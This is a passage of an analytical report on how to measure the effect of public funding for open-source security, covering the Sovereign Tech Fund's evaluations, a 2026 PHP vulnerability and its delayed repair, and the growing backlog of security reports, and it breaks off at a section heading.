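Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund at first judged its results mostly by asking the people it paid. Its *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) draws on interviews with six of the nine projects in the fund's first round, which had contracts of around €200,000 for six months' work. The interviewers came from outside the programme team, but projects could choose whether to take part, and nobody interviewed unfunded projects for comparison. The report came out in April, a month before the contracts were due to end, so it couldn't show whether the benefits lasted.

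The interviews contain direct evidence about additionality. Most projects used the money to speed up urgent work that they would otherwise have had to fit around paid support contracts. One interviewee said that without the fund they would have done the work in a way that was "maybe less ambitious, slower". In that case, only the gains in speed and quality were additional. Another project set up an emergency rota covering every time zone, so it no longer relied only on volunteers when something broke.

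The fund concluded that uniform metrics couldn't measure its projects' success. Most of this software doesn't track its users, and a single download can put a library into a phone's operating system and so onto a vast number of devices, which is a good reason to ignore download counts. But some common measures are still possible, because a project can record when it received a report of a serious flaw and when it released the fix without tracking any users.

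The 2025 fellowship evaluation covers all six fellows, according to hugovk, who was one of them, so it avoids the risk of reflecting only the views of people who chose to take part. Like the pilot report, it relies on interviews and maintainers' self-reported results.

Hugovk's own account lists 6,642 contributions on GitHub and 55 software releases under the heading "Arbitrary statistics". These totals are a poor measure of the fellowship's effect, since Python would surely have released version 3.14 without it. Two smaller examples are better evidence of what the paid time changed. Hugovk built a dashboard that helped the team close hundreds of issues and finish some forgotten fixes for older versions, including security fixes. When new code failed its tests on a release day, hugovk could wait for the contributor to repair it, whereas some other release managers had removed similar changes.

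Interviewees who hope for another contract may not want to criticise the funder. Domenech Burin acknowledges this and adds that when the agency asks maintainers which metrics would show their project's long-term health, they may mistakenly think it wants proof that they did the work. In a September 2026 report, the German research organisations ZEW and Agora Digital gave the agency 3.8 out of 5 for how well it directs its policy towards impact. One of the main gaps was a lack of quantitative evidence.

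### Estimating what would have happened

Domenech Burin's thesis, *Measuring the Invisible*, estimates the fund's effect on 12 code repositories belonging to four of its early projects: five from PyPI, three each from RubyGems and Fortran, and one from curl.

Domenech Burin first searched a public list of a million important projects for unfunded repositories that the agency might plausibly have chosen. Domenech Burin then calculated a propensity score for each package, which is the estimated probability that a package with its characteristics would get funding. The characteristics were the number of other packages and repositories that depended on it, its popularity ranking, whether a company owned it, how many GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) it, and how many had forked (copied) it. Each funded package was paired with the unfunded one whose score was closest. Because one repository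 can hold many packages, the pairing produced 62 comparison repositories for the 12 funded ones.

No single repository among the 62 behaves just like curl, so the ordinary synthetic control method looks for a weighted average of unfunded projects, say 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third, that closely follows curl's past. If this average matched curl well for years before the contract, the average's later path is a reasonable estimate of how curl would have fared without the money.

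The study used a generalised version of the method, which can handle several funded repositories whose contracts began at different times. It assumes that activity everywhere reflects a few hidden trends, which affect some repositories more than others:

Yᵢₜ = λᵢ₁f₁ₜ + λᵢ₂f₂ₜ + … + λᵢᵣfᵣₜ + δᵢₜDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the logarithm of an outcome, such as repository i's commits in quarter t. Each f is a hidden trend, and each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the repository follows that trend. D is 1 once the repository has a contract and 0 before then, δ is the effect of the funding, and ε is the error. The calculation goes as follows:

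1. Estimate the hidden trends from the 62 unfunded repositories alone.
2. Estimate each funded repository's loadings from its record before the contract.
3. Combine the trends and loadings to predict what would have happened after the contract without funding, and subtract the prediction from what did happen.

Suppose there is only one trend, which averages 5 before a contract and 6 after it. A repository whose logarithm of commits averaged 4 before the contract has a loading of 0.8, so its predicted average afterwards is 4.8, or about 122 commits a quarter. If the actual average is 5.69, or about 296 commits, the estimated effect is 0.89 in logarithms. That is an increase of e^0.89 − 1, or about 144%.

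The study also found a 144% increase in commits, averaged over the funded repositories. It used between three and seven trends, depending on the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.0064 |
| New proposed changes | +138% | 0.0380 |
| Merged changes | +176% | 0.0397 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.0585 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.1559 |
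| Contributors | +3% | 0.9346 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the funding had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the top four of the seven results are significant.

Domenech Burin concludes that the money got existing developers to do more but didn't bring in new ones or clear old issues faster. The finding about new contributors is plausible, because the estimate is close to zero and the contracts mainly paid for specific work. The finding about closed issues is much weaker. The estimate is +127%, so funded repositories may well have closed more than twice as many issues as they otherwise would have, but the data are too noisy to rule out no increase.

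### How well the result holds up

The agency that employs Domenech Burin benefits from a favourable result. The study reports its disappointing findings as openly as its good ones, and anyone can download the code. An independent team should use it to repeat the analysis, because several details need checking.

Testing seven outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. If the funding had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.007. Only commits and new issues pass. The correction is overly strict when outcomes rise and fall together, as commits and merged changes tend to, so the other two positive results are still some evidence that the funding had an effect.

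The matching also left differences between the groups. It reduced the average gap from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.12, but three of the six characteristics stayed above the usual limit of 0.10. These were stars, forks and the number of dependent repositories, which all measure popularity. The gap in stars grew from 0.13 to 0.18. The hidden trends may correct for some of this, but they are less likely to correct for what the matching ignored, such as a project's age, how neglected it was and whether anyone was ready to do the work. The fund picks projects that have a plan and people to carry it out, and those projects might have become busier even without a contract.

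The amount of historical data is also unclear. The study reports using data from 2015 onwards, with 54 quarters for each repository before the funding. But the pilot contracts began in November 2022, only 31 full quarters after the start of 2015, and fewer than 54 quarters had passed even by the time the study was published. The number may be an error, or the data may begin earlier than stated, but the second step of the calculation depends on the length of each repository's record. The study also describes PyPI as part of the pilot round, while the Sovereign Tech Fund's 2023 report does not list it among the nine pilot projects.

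Before the funding began, the model's typical prediction of commits for one repository in one quarter was wrong by a factor of about 2.2 (based on a mean squared error of 0.64, though the text of the study gives 0.71). The estimated effect of the funding is only slightly larger, a factor of 2.4. Averaging over many quarters and repositories cancels out much of the error, but the 12 repositories belong to only four projects, and a busy year at PyPI could affect five of the repositories at once. Domenech Burin seems right to treat the percentages as showing the direction of the effect rather than its precise size.

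PyPI and RubyGems, which account for eight of the 12 repositories, have also had support from another funder, Alpha-Omega. If Alpha-Omega's money increased activity in the same repositories, the study's estimate of the effect of German funding would include that increase.

The statistical result is strongest for new issues, but it is also the hardest to interpret. More issues could mean that more people are using and discussing the software. Developers may also open an issue for each task in a new contract, in which case the count partly reflects the contract. Domenech Burin notes that AI-generated reports now add noise to this measure, and a project as famous as curl probably receives more of them than most of the comparison projects.

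On balance, the contracts probably increased the amount of coding rather than only paying developers for work they were already doing. But more code is close to being an output, since the agency paid developers to change code.

None of the seven outcomes measures security. A project could double its commits by adding features that have flaws of their own. A security funder should look into the estimate for releases, because users get a repair only when the project releases it. If releases did fall by half, some finished repairs may have taken longer to reach users. But the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance, and the model predicted releases poorly before the funding, so the drop may not be real.

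The agency has since helped develop a better source of data, a tool called signals that searches a repository's history for evidence of good security practices and records when each one appeared or disappeared. Domenech Burin says this makes it possible to compare practices before and after a contract. Much of the agency's other data comes from ecosyste.ms, a public dataset that depends on one underfunded maintainer, so the evaluation, like the projects it covers, relies on underfunded maintenance.

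### Evidence from donations and sponsorship

Researchers who study donations can draw on far more cases because so many developers use GitHub Sponsors, but they face the same difficulty because donors don't choose developers at random. *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that sponsored developers are more active than others, and *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that a developer's follower count is the best predictor of sponsorship. Both results could arise if sponsorship had no effect and people simply gave money to busy, well-known developers.

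An evaluator who compares a developer's work in the months before and after they joined GitHub Sponsors could credit donations with work the developer did to attract them. *My GitHub Sponsors profile is live!* (2024) analysed more than 10,000 tweets that linked to sponsorship profiles and found that developers did more open-source work than usual in the week they advertised their own profile.

In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used data on about 100,000 GitHub users to separate the effect of joining the sponsorship scheme from the effect of being paid through it. Developers who joined increased their output, although joining itself brought no money. Those who then received sponsorship created fewer new repositories, whatever the amount. They also did less community work, but their coding effort did not fall. In *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source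 Software*, Medappa and Tunc found that sponsorship increased maintenance. Sponsored developers created about as much new software as before, except those most involved in the community, who created less. Sponsored developers also asked and answered fewer questions on a knowledge-sharing site.

A funder who wants software maintained needn't worry if developers start fewer new projects, and might even welcome it, because every new project also needs maintenance. A drop in community work is more serious, because that work can include helping newcomers who might later help with maintenance. The benefits may also fade, as *Who, What, Why and How?* found a short-term increase in development activity followed by a slight long-term decrease.

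Studies disagree on whether donations lead to faster repairs. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024) cites some in which donations led developers to respond to issues faster, and another in which their overall impact seemed trivial. *Are Donation Badges Appealing?* (Nakasai, Hata and Matsumoto, 2018) examined how quickly developers of Eclipse respond to bug reports that carry a donor's badge. If developers answer donors sooner by making others wait longer, the project as a whole gets no faster.

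Donations also have no effect until they are spent. *How to Not Get Rich*, by Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, found that only nine projects in its sample, or 15%, had spent more than three quarters of the donations they had raised, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Empirical Study of Donations in Open Source* (2021). Kimura, Nourry and Higo studied spending on Open Collective, a platform where projects raise and spend money publicly. They found that projects that spent substantial amounts on development had better growth in commits and mostly paid existing contributors. But a growing project also has more work to pay for, so the growth may have caused the spending.

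The evidence most relevant to security comes from a study of the 1,000 most downloaded Python and JavaScript packages, cited in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source*. The study found a moderate correlation between general funding and good security practices, and projects with more sources of money had better practices. Well-organised projects are probably better at both raising money and following good practices, so the correlation doesn't show that a grant would improve a disorganised project.

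### Drawing lots between near-tied applicants

A funder could get much better evidence by planning the evaluation before it awards the money. Domenech Burin thinks randomised trials are unlikely, because agencies choose projects using their own knowledge and have limited budgets. In 2024, Osborne and colleagues knew of no such trials in research on open-source funding, which they attributed largely to impracticality. These objections are convincing against choosing every grantee by lottery, but much less so against using a lottery only when reviewers can't rank one applicant above another. Switzerland's national research funder already draws lots in such cases.

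Suppose a fund has 120 eligible applicants and enough money for 40. Reviewers could approve the best 20, reject the weakest 60, and draw 20 winners at random from the remaining 40. The winners and losers of the draw should then, on average, be equally popular, neglected and keen to do the work, so the difference in their later results estimates the effect of a grant. This estimate applies only to borderline applicants, and the strongest ones might gain more or less.

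A fund that refused to choose by lottery could compare applicants just above and just below its cut-off. A project that scores 71 out of 100 is probably much like one that scores 69, even if only the first gets a contract. This is also regression discontinuity, but the cut-off is a score rather than the date of Heartbleed. The German fund would have to score each application numerically and award contracts in order of score. It would also need more applicants than for a lottery, often two or three times as many, because only those near the cut-off are comparable.

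Domenech Burin wanted to use shortlisted but unfunded projects as the comparison group, but couldn't because those projects hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data. The agency could ask for permission on the application form, as long as it made clear that refusing wouldn't hurt an applicant's chances. In the pilot round, the fund chose nine projects from over 50 candidates, which would have left about 40 for the comparison group if they had all agreed.

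The main outcome should be repair time, counted from the day maintainers receive a serious report to the day they release a fix. A funder should also measure how long users stay at risk. One way to define this unpatched exposure is

X = Σᵥ Σₜ Nᵥ(t)

where Nᵥ(t) is the number of dependent packages still using a version with flaw v on day t. Suppose 10,000 packages use a library that takes 30 days to fix a flaw. The exposure by then is 300,000 package-days. If half of the packages update immediately and the other half take another 60 days, that adds a further 300,000. A grant that halved the repair time would save 150,000 package-days, or a quarter of the total. Making the update easier to install might save more.

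Both measures could penalise a project for using its grant well, because a funded team may search harder for flaws and every flaw it finds adds to its measured exposure. Researchers could avoid this by using flaws that somebody else has found. For example, when a vulnerability appears in a library that both funded and unfunded projects depend on, researchers can start timing all of them from the same day. Scanning every project with the same AI tool would also treat them equally, but it would send unfunded maintainers more reports without helping them do the work.

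### Sample size, cost and fairness

A trial has to include enough projects to tell an effect from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

projects, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of repair time across projects and Δ is the effect on the same scale. If σ is 1, a trial needs 33 projects in each group to detect a halving of repair time, and about 190 to detect a cut of a quarter.

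At the German fund's average of €355,000 per project, the 33 grants would cost about €12 million and the 190 would cost €67 million. The fund would spend most of this money anyway, but its 2024 budget was only €19.5 million, so it could detect a large effect within a few years but would probably miss a moderate one. A trial of fellowships would be cheaper, because the pilot paid each fellow up to €78,000 a year. Thirty-three fellows would cost at most €2.6 million, though at 14 places a year the trial would take three rounds, even if a lottery decided every place. NLnet has plenty of applicants, but few of its grants pay for upkeep.

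A fund with money for 40 of 120 projects has to turn down 80 however it chooses, which weakens the main ethical objection to a lottery, that it would leave some critical projects without help. The objection is much stronger in an emergency, so a project with a known serious flaw should get help outside the trial. Maintainers who lose the draw also shouldn't have to do unpaid paperwork for researchers. The researchers could use existing records or pay maintainers for their time.

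Unlike most grant trials, a security trial also risks helping attackers, who would find it very useful to know which unfunded projects take longest to fix their flaws. Researchers would have to keep the results for individual projects private, at least until those flaws were fixed, and publish only averages for each group. This would make the results harder for outsiders to check, so an independent body should have access to the full data.

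Some projects that lose the lottery would find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less effective than they are. Researchers should still count every project in the group it was drawn into, because the projects that find other money are probably better organised, and moving them would make the two groups less comparable. The result would then show what this fund adds alongside other funders, which is what its managers need to know. Several libraries often share a maintainer, so the lottery should select teams instead of repositories.

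The researchers would also need to keep measuring after the contracts ended, perhaps for three years, because a project may fix flaws quickly only while someone is paid to do it. No trial of this size could show that grants prevent another Heartbleed, because such disasters are too rare.

Domenech Burin says the agency plans to start collecting metrics as soon as a project applies to the fund. If the agency kept collecting them for rejected applicants, with their permission, it could make a much fairer comparison than the one with 62 matched repositories, even without a lottery.

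## The PHP flaws of 2026: an audit paid for, a repair delayed

In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit of PHP, a programming language for web servers. The audit did well, judged by the flaws that the auditors found and the project fixed. PHP was an excellent choice for a funder looking for critical and neglected software. By common estimates, around 70% of websites use it, including every site built with WordPress or Drupal, yet in 2024 its foundation could pay only ten developers, some of them part-time.

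On 21 October 2026, PHP released emergency repairs for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. A PHP developer had seen the first signs of one of them two years earlier.

### What the auditors found, and what they didn't

The audit was one of four PHP projects that the German agency supported, according to *Impact and Transparency Report 2023* (Pronskiy, 2024). The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays developers to work on the language, organised it with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, and the security firm Quarkslab carried it out over two months. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* describes how the auditors identified the most likely attacks, read code by hand, tested it as it ran and checked its cryptography. The budget covered only the most critical components. A bigger budget would have allowed a wider audit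 but probably not a complete one, which would take years (PHP Architect, 2025).

Quarkslab reported 27 issues. Three were serious security problems, five were moderate, nine were minor and ten were for information only. When the foundation published the results in April 2025, it said PHP's developers had addressed all the issues.

The memory flaw that caused the emergency wasn't one of the 27. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a foundation contractor noticed it in 2024 while fixing something Quarkslab had reported. The auditors didn't find the flaw themselves, but without their report the contractor might not have been looking at that code.

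At the time, somebody suggested a theoretical attack, but nobody found a practical one, and other problems had obvious consequences. The security team still drew up several possible repairs. Each had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs, giving attackers a new way to overload a server, or forcing changes on the authors of many independent extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't settle on one. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well enough also had many other tasks, so the work stalled and restarted over several months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources.

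Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. That is too harsh if, as the foundation says, the team designed repairs but released none of them.

In April 2025 the foundation said developers had addressed every issue. That may well have been accurate, since the statement covered only the issues on the auditors' list. But a funder who read it would have had no reason to ask whether other issues were still unresolved.

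### From a suspicion to an emergency

In May 2026 the PHP Foundation announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, the security fund backed by large technology companies, to help PHP projects cope with AI-assisted bug hunting. The grant paid for one full-time security engineer for six months. The foundation gave the post to Volker Dusch, whose tasks included planning for after the grant ended. According to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), Dusch began by asking PHP projects what they needed, recruiting volunteers and scanning code. The foundation added Alexandre Daubois in July to handle security reports and Daniel Scherzer in September to make PHP more robust.

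Alpha-Omega had also helped the foundation scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model earlier in the year, but the foundation says only later reports made the danger clear. The foundation had got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models, and the security firm Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same underlying cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. OpenAI and the cloud-security company Wiz found further attacks over the following weeks.

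The repair then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff and took about ten weeks. Dusch gives some of the reasons in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The same mistake could occur in many places, and missing one would mean another release. PHP also publishes only source code, so Linux distributions and other suppliers had to prepare the versions that people install. The team helped arrange fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports, and worked with firewall companies to protect sites that were slow to update.

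The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. On the afternoon of 20 October, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), their identifiers began to circulate online with a severity score of 10 out of 10, though the real score was 9.2. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user says they hadn't known about the restrictions. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Then Chainguard, a supplier that had received the repair in advance, released it to the public more than six hours before everyone else.

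Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified publishing the company's repair before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. Once one supplier publishes a repair, an attacker can study it while most users still have no update. PHP moved its own release from 22 to 21 October, but didn't publish immediately because other distributors were still preparing their updates.

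### How much damage followed

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many did so as a precaution before the repairs came out, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026), so the number of closures doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

The internet company Cloudflare recorded millions of attempted attacks. The PHP Foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws before they became public, or on sites that had installed the repair (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover sites that hadn't installed the repair. According to *Die Rechnung kommt als Patch* (2026), within five days the US cybersecurity agency CISA had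 listed both flaws as under active attack, and a laboratory at Delft University of Technology had counted more than 50,000 attack requests.

The confirmed damage is small for a flaw in software this common, but the total is still unknown. Greig cites a survey that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running versions that PHP no longer supports. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never be repaired.

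*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical problems on 19 November, one of which was an incomplete repair from October. If Dusch's six months started in May, the original funding for the post was due to end around then.

### The foundation's income and staff

The last column below shows what the foundation had left at the end of each year. It is the running total of money received minus money spent, calculated from the accounts in The PHP Foundation (2026).

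| Year | Donated | Received after fees | Spent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $712,484 | $622,211 | $133,285 | $488,926 |
| 2023 | $478,767 | $418,669 | $275,181 | $632,414 |
| 2024 | $683,550 | $600,440 | $635,487 | $597,367 |
| 2025 | $730,534 | $645,191 | $784,376 | $458,182 |

Donations in 2025 came to about 14 cents for each of those 5.1 million addresses. The foundation had 536 donors that year, substantially fewer than in 2024. It spent more than it received so it could keep its developers.

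The team has grown slowly. The PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) mentions ten developers in 2024, and there were 11 at the end of 2025. Its *Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the core team at 13 in the middle of 2026. By October there were 14 contractors, most of them part-time, and Barron was the only full-time member of staff. This is compatible with Dusch's statement that the foundation pays three developers, who did most of the repair, to work full time, because those three are contractors.

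### Would more money have prevented the delay?

The main evidence about the delay is the foundation's own account, published in a post that asked companies for donations, so the foundation had a reason to stress its lack of resources. Its criticism of the decision process is less an admission of fault than it looks, because the PHP security team is separate from the foundation, although some people work for both.

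One case also can't show which cause was decisive. After 11 August 2026 the team knew the flaw was dangerous, had more colleagues and could drop its other work, so the faster progress could have come from any of these changes. The case can't show how often audits leave a dangerous problem unresolved, either. People are studying PHP because a suspicion the project had set aside turned out to be right, and other projects have presumably set aside many suspicions that never mattered.

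Lack of money explains only part of what happened. At the end of 2024 the foundation had nearly a year's spending in reserve, so it could have paid somebody to work on the repair for three months. It had reason to be careful, since a small charity should keep reserves and its income was below its spending. But more money would not have settled which of its repairs the team should choose.

Money mattered much more in the emergency. The foundation says that without its funding, several people couldn't have worked on the flaws full time, and eventually around the clock. That is plausible, since few volunteers can leave their jobs for ten weeks. The show notes for PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* go further and credit the foundation's funding with PHP being ready to respond. PHP was ready in August 2026, but the foundation had also been paying developers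 throughout the two years in which the flaw went unrepaired.

A funder should still budget for repairs with every audit, which the Sovereign Tech Agency's audit service doesn't normally do. PHP was better off than most projects because it had paid developers, but even there a difficult repair had to compete with their other work.

The repair money should pay for hours of work, not a fixed fee for each finding. A fee for each of the 27 findings would have rewarded the quick fixes and paid nothing for the problem that wasn't on the list. In 2025 the German agency paid for 530 hours of work to modernise the way PHP handles files and network connections. At $100 an hour, the same number of hours would have cost $53,000 and given one developer about 13 weeks on the memory problem. The case gives no basis for a standard ratio of repair money to audit money. A funder could hold back a sum, release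 it once the project knows what needs fixing, and put anything left over towards the next audit.

### Specialists with other work to do

PHP has a shortage of specialists, but fixing the flaw didn't require new ones. Dusch credits the repair to Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, and the foundation thanked Ilija Tovilo, Arnaud Le Blanc and Jakub Zelenka, among others, for their part in the 2024 audit.

In between, all three were busy with other work. In 2025 Tovilo made more changes to PHP's core than anyone else on the team and developed a proposal for a new language feature. Le Blanc found a way to keep PHP fast without relying on one particular compiler, and Zelenka led long investigations of other security problems. This work was worthwhile, but it suggests that the specialists' lack of free time was a bigger problem than a shortage of specialists.

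A funder could therefore pay for a specialist to put other work aside until a repair is finished. It should also check who will do the work on any new project it funds. The agency's 530-hour contract was useful, but Zelenka wrote several of the proposals in that area, so some of those hours may have come from someone the security team also needed.

In the longer term, PHP needs more people who can do this work. Barron (2026), in *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open*, warns that the foundation's contractor roles aren't for PHP developers. PHP itself is written in C, a much lower-level language, so few of the many people who use PHP are qualified. A funder could pay a newcomer to work beside Tovilo or Le Blanc on ordinary repairs. This would achieve little in the first year but might give PHP a fourth or fifth person to call on in an emergency.

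The surge in AI-assisted reports makes the shortage worse. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) says that between 1 July and mid-October 2026 the team published 15 vulnerabilities, closed another 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, and still had a backlog. The surge would have made the repair harder to resume in 2026, though it can't explain why the work stalled in 2024.

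### Nobody could settle the argument

The consensus rule probably prolonged the delay more than the budget did. Suppose each of a team's five members has a 70% chance of accepting any given repair, independently of the others. All five will accept a repair only 17% of the time, so even with three repairs to choose from, there is a 58% chance that none gets through. If three votes are enough, each repair has an 84% chance of passing, and the chance that all three fail is below 1%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a group of people who mostly want to act can end up doing nothing.

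Consensus can also stop a bad repair. A faulty change to PHP's memory handling could break millions of sites, and one dissenting expert may be the only person who has noticed the problem. A majority can release a bad repair more quickly. The security team has started moving towards majority decisions, which seems sensible as long as somebody records and tests the minority's objections.

Robertson (2026), in *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, suggests a useful question for funders of maintenance: is a proposed change waiting for a reviewer, or for someone with the authority to decide? Robertson used to choose which open-source projects the web company GoDaddy supported, including the PHP Foundation. The foundation's contractors reviewed or commented on 1,685 changes from other people in 2025. Paying for more reviews would help clear a queue of unread changes, but it would not help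 settle a disagreement over the memory repair.

The foundation couldn't have imposed a decision either, because it has no authority over the language. It says its leaders would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose repair is stuck on difficult trade-offs. They could offer money, free up a developer or press for an answer, but PHP's community would still have to choose the repair.

Before paying for an audit, a funder should therefore ask the project who will decide on a repair, and by when, if its experts can't agree. This could be a release manager, an elected committee or an outside engineer whom everyone trusts. The funder shouldn't make the decision itself, since it knows less about the code and won't have to live with the result. For a serious problem, the deadline might be 90 days, by which time the project would choose a repair or explain in writing why waiting was safer.

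### A danger that looked theoretical

The team's judgement in 2024 was more reasonable than it now appears. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that proving the flaws exploitable took a chain of steps close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that AI made it much easier. Wiz has an interest in making its discovery sound difficult, but the team had looked for a practical attack in 2024 and not found one.

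A repair is worth making when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that someone will find a working attack, H is the harm if they do and C is the cost of the repair, including anything it breaks. Suppose an emergency would cost $50 for each of the 5.1 million addresses, or $255 million in total, and a repair that broke some older programs would cost $1 for each, or $5.1 million. The repair is then worthwhile only if p is above 2%. A team that put the probability at 1% would be right to wait, and one that put it at 10% should act immediately. These amounts are invented, but they show how better attack tools could turn a defensible delay into a dangerous one without any change to PHP's code.

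Underestimation of the risk therefore explains the early part of the delay better than the later part. By the spring of 2026, AI models were finding old flaws in some of the most closely studied software in the world, so even a theoretical attack on PHP should have been reassessed.

A funder could check what remains open a year after each audit. For PHP, that check would have come in April 2026, four months before Calif's report. The funder would have had to ask the maintainers what else had worried them during the repairs and what they had put off. Reviewing only the 27 findings would have achieved nothing, because the developers had already dealt with those. The people who scanned PHP with Mythos could then have started with the maintainers' answers.

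Such a list would be very useful to an attacker, so it should stay with the project's security team. The funder needs to know only how many serious problems are open, how long each has waited and who is responsible for the next decision. It should also bring the check forward whenever a new model makes attacks much easier to find. Under a yearly schedule, a project can end up relying on a judgement that was sound when its developers made it but is now months out of date.

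## Paying for sudden surges in work

PHP already had paid developers when its suspicion became an emergency in August 2026. Most projects have none, and more of them are now getting security reports. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects are opening a private channel for such reports and that researchers are using it at record scale. A German contract or an NGI Zero grant takes about six months to arrive, and in that time a manageable queue of reports can grow too long to handle.

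### How a queue grows while a funder decides

OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Suppose, for illustration, that each message is a report that takes six hours to handle, and that one full-time person has 150 hours a month for this work. That person can handle 25 reports a month. Nine reports need 0.36 of a full-time person, and 70 need 2.8. With one person, 45 reports go unanswered each month. If a grant decision takes six months, 270 reports are waiting by the end. If 15% of them are real vulnerabilities, the lower end of the range at curl in the spring, about 40 vulnerabilities are waiting unread.

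The backlog after t months is

B = t × (r − nH/h)

where r is the number of reports arriving each month, n is the number of people, H is the hours each person has and h is the hours each report takes. If the expression in brackets is negative, the team can keep up.

When the grant arrives, it has to cover the backlog as well as the new reports. Two extra engineers would bring the team to three, who could handle 75 reports a month. Since 70 new reports arrive each month, clearing the backlog of 270 would take four and a half years. With three extra engineers, it would take nine months. If the funder had decided in one month instead of six, only 45 reports would have been waiting, and two extra engineers could have cleared them in nine months. The five-month delay therefore adds the cost of another engineer for nine months, or $150,000 at $200,000 a year, and leaves users exposed for longer.

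A funder can also reduce the time each report takes. Christopher Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours gives a very wide range of results for 70 reports a month:

| Hours per report | Reports one person can handle each month | People needed | Backlog after six months with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 | 3.7 | 308 |
| 6 | 25 | 2.8 | 270 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 195 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.4 | 120 |
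| 2 | 75 | 0.9 | 0 |

Better triage that cut the time from six hours to three would save 210 hours a month, the work of 1.4 engineers. At the same salary that is worth $280,000 a year to this one project. It still wouldn't stop the backlog growing. Nor would removing duplicates alone: if 30% of the reports were duplicates, 49 would remain, and at six hours each that is still nearly twice what one person can handle. But 49 reports at three hours each take 147 hours, so with both improvements one person could just keep up. (The real saving from removing duplicates would be smaller, because a maintainer can usually recognise one in less than six hours.)

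### Akrites

The Linux Foundation launched a shared response team called Akrites on 25 June 2026. Its announcement (Linux Foundation, 2026) lists 19 founding backers, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, large cloud companies, two banks and several firms that sell security software. Alpha-Omega is providing seed funding, though the announcement doesn't include the amount.

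Akrites also gets staff from its members. Each must donate one to ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership tier, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). Donated engineers may be more useful than cash of the same value, because people who can do this work are hard to recruit quickly. But their employer may want them back when its own products have urgent problems.

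Akrites takes in a report, removes duplicates and checks that the flaw is real, prepares a repair, and then coordinates disclosure. Francis Perron, who directs the response team, wrote on a security mailing list (*Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, 2026) that Akrites won't simply pass generic findings to projects and will normally have a patch ready before it discloses a flaw. It will also try to involve maintainers early in writing the patch, and will follow larger projects' existing reporting procedures.

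This is a better division of work than a bounty, which pays the finder and leaves the rest to the project. It is less clear whether Akrites has enough people. Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports in two months and that about 30% were duplicates. If "thousands" means 2,000, that is about 700 distinct reports a month. At six hours each, handling them would take 28 full-time engineers. The 19 founding backers would supply 19 engineers if each gave the minimum and 190 if each gave the maximum, assuming the engineers all worked on Akrites full time. The minimum would be too few, even without counting the extra time needed to write difficult repairs.

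In August, Akrites still had only a first draft of its software. Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September, after a security audit and tests with both real and invented data. Akrites doesn't appear to have published a count of completed repairs since then, so its value remains unproven. Even on schedule, the team would have needed more than two months to start taking automated reports, which is a good reason to build such a service before a surge.

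### Gold Eagle

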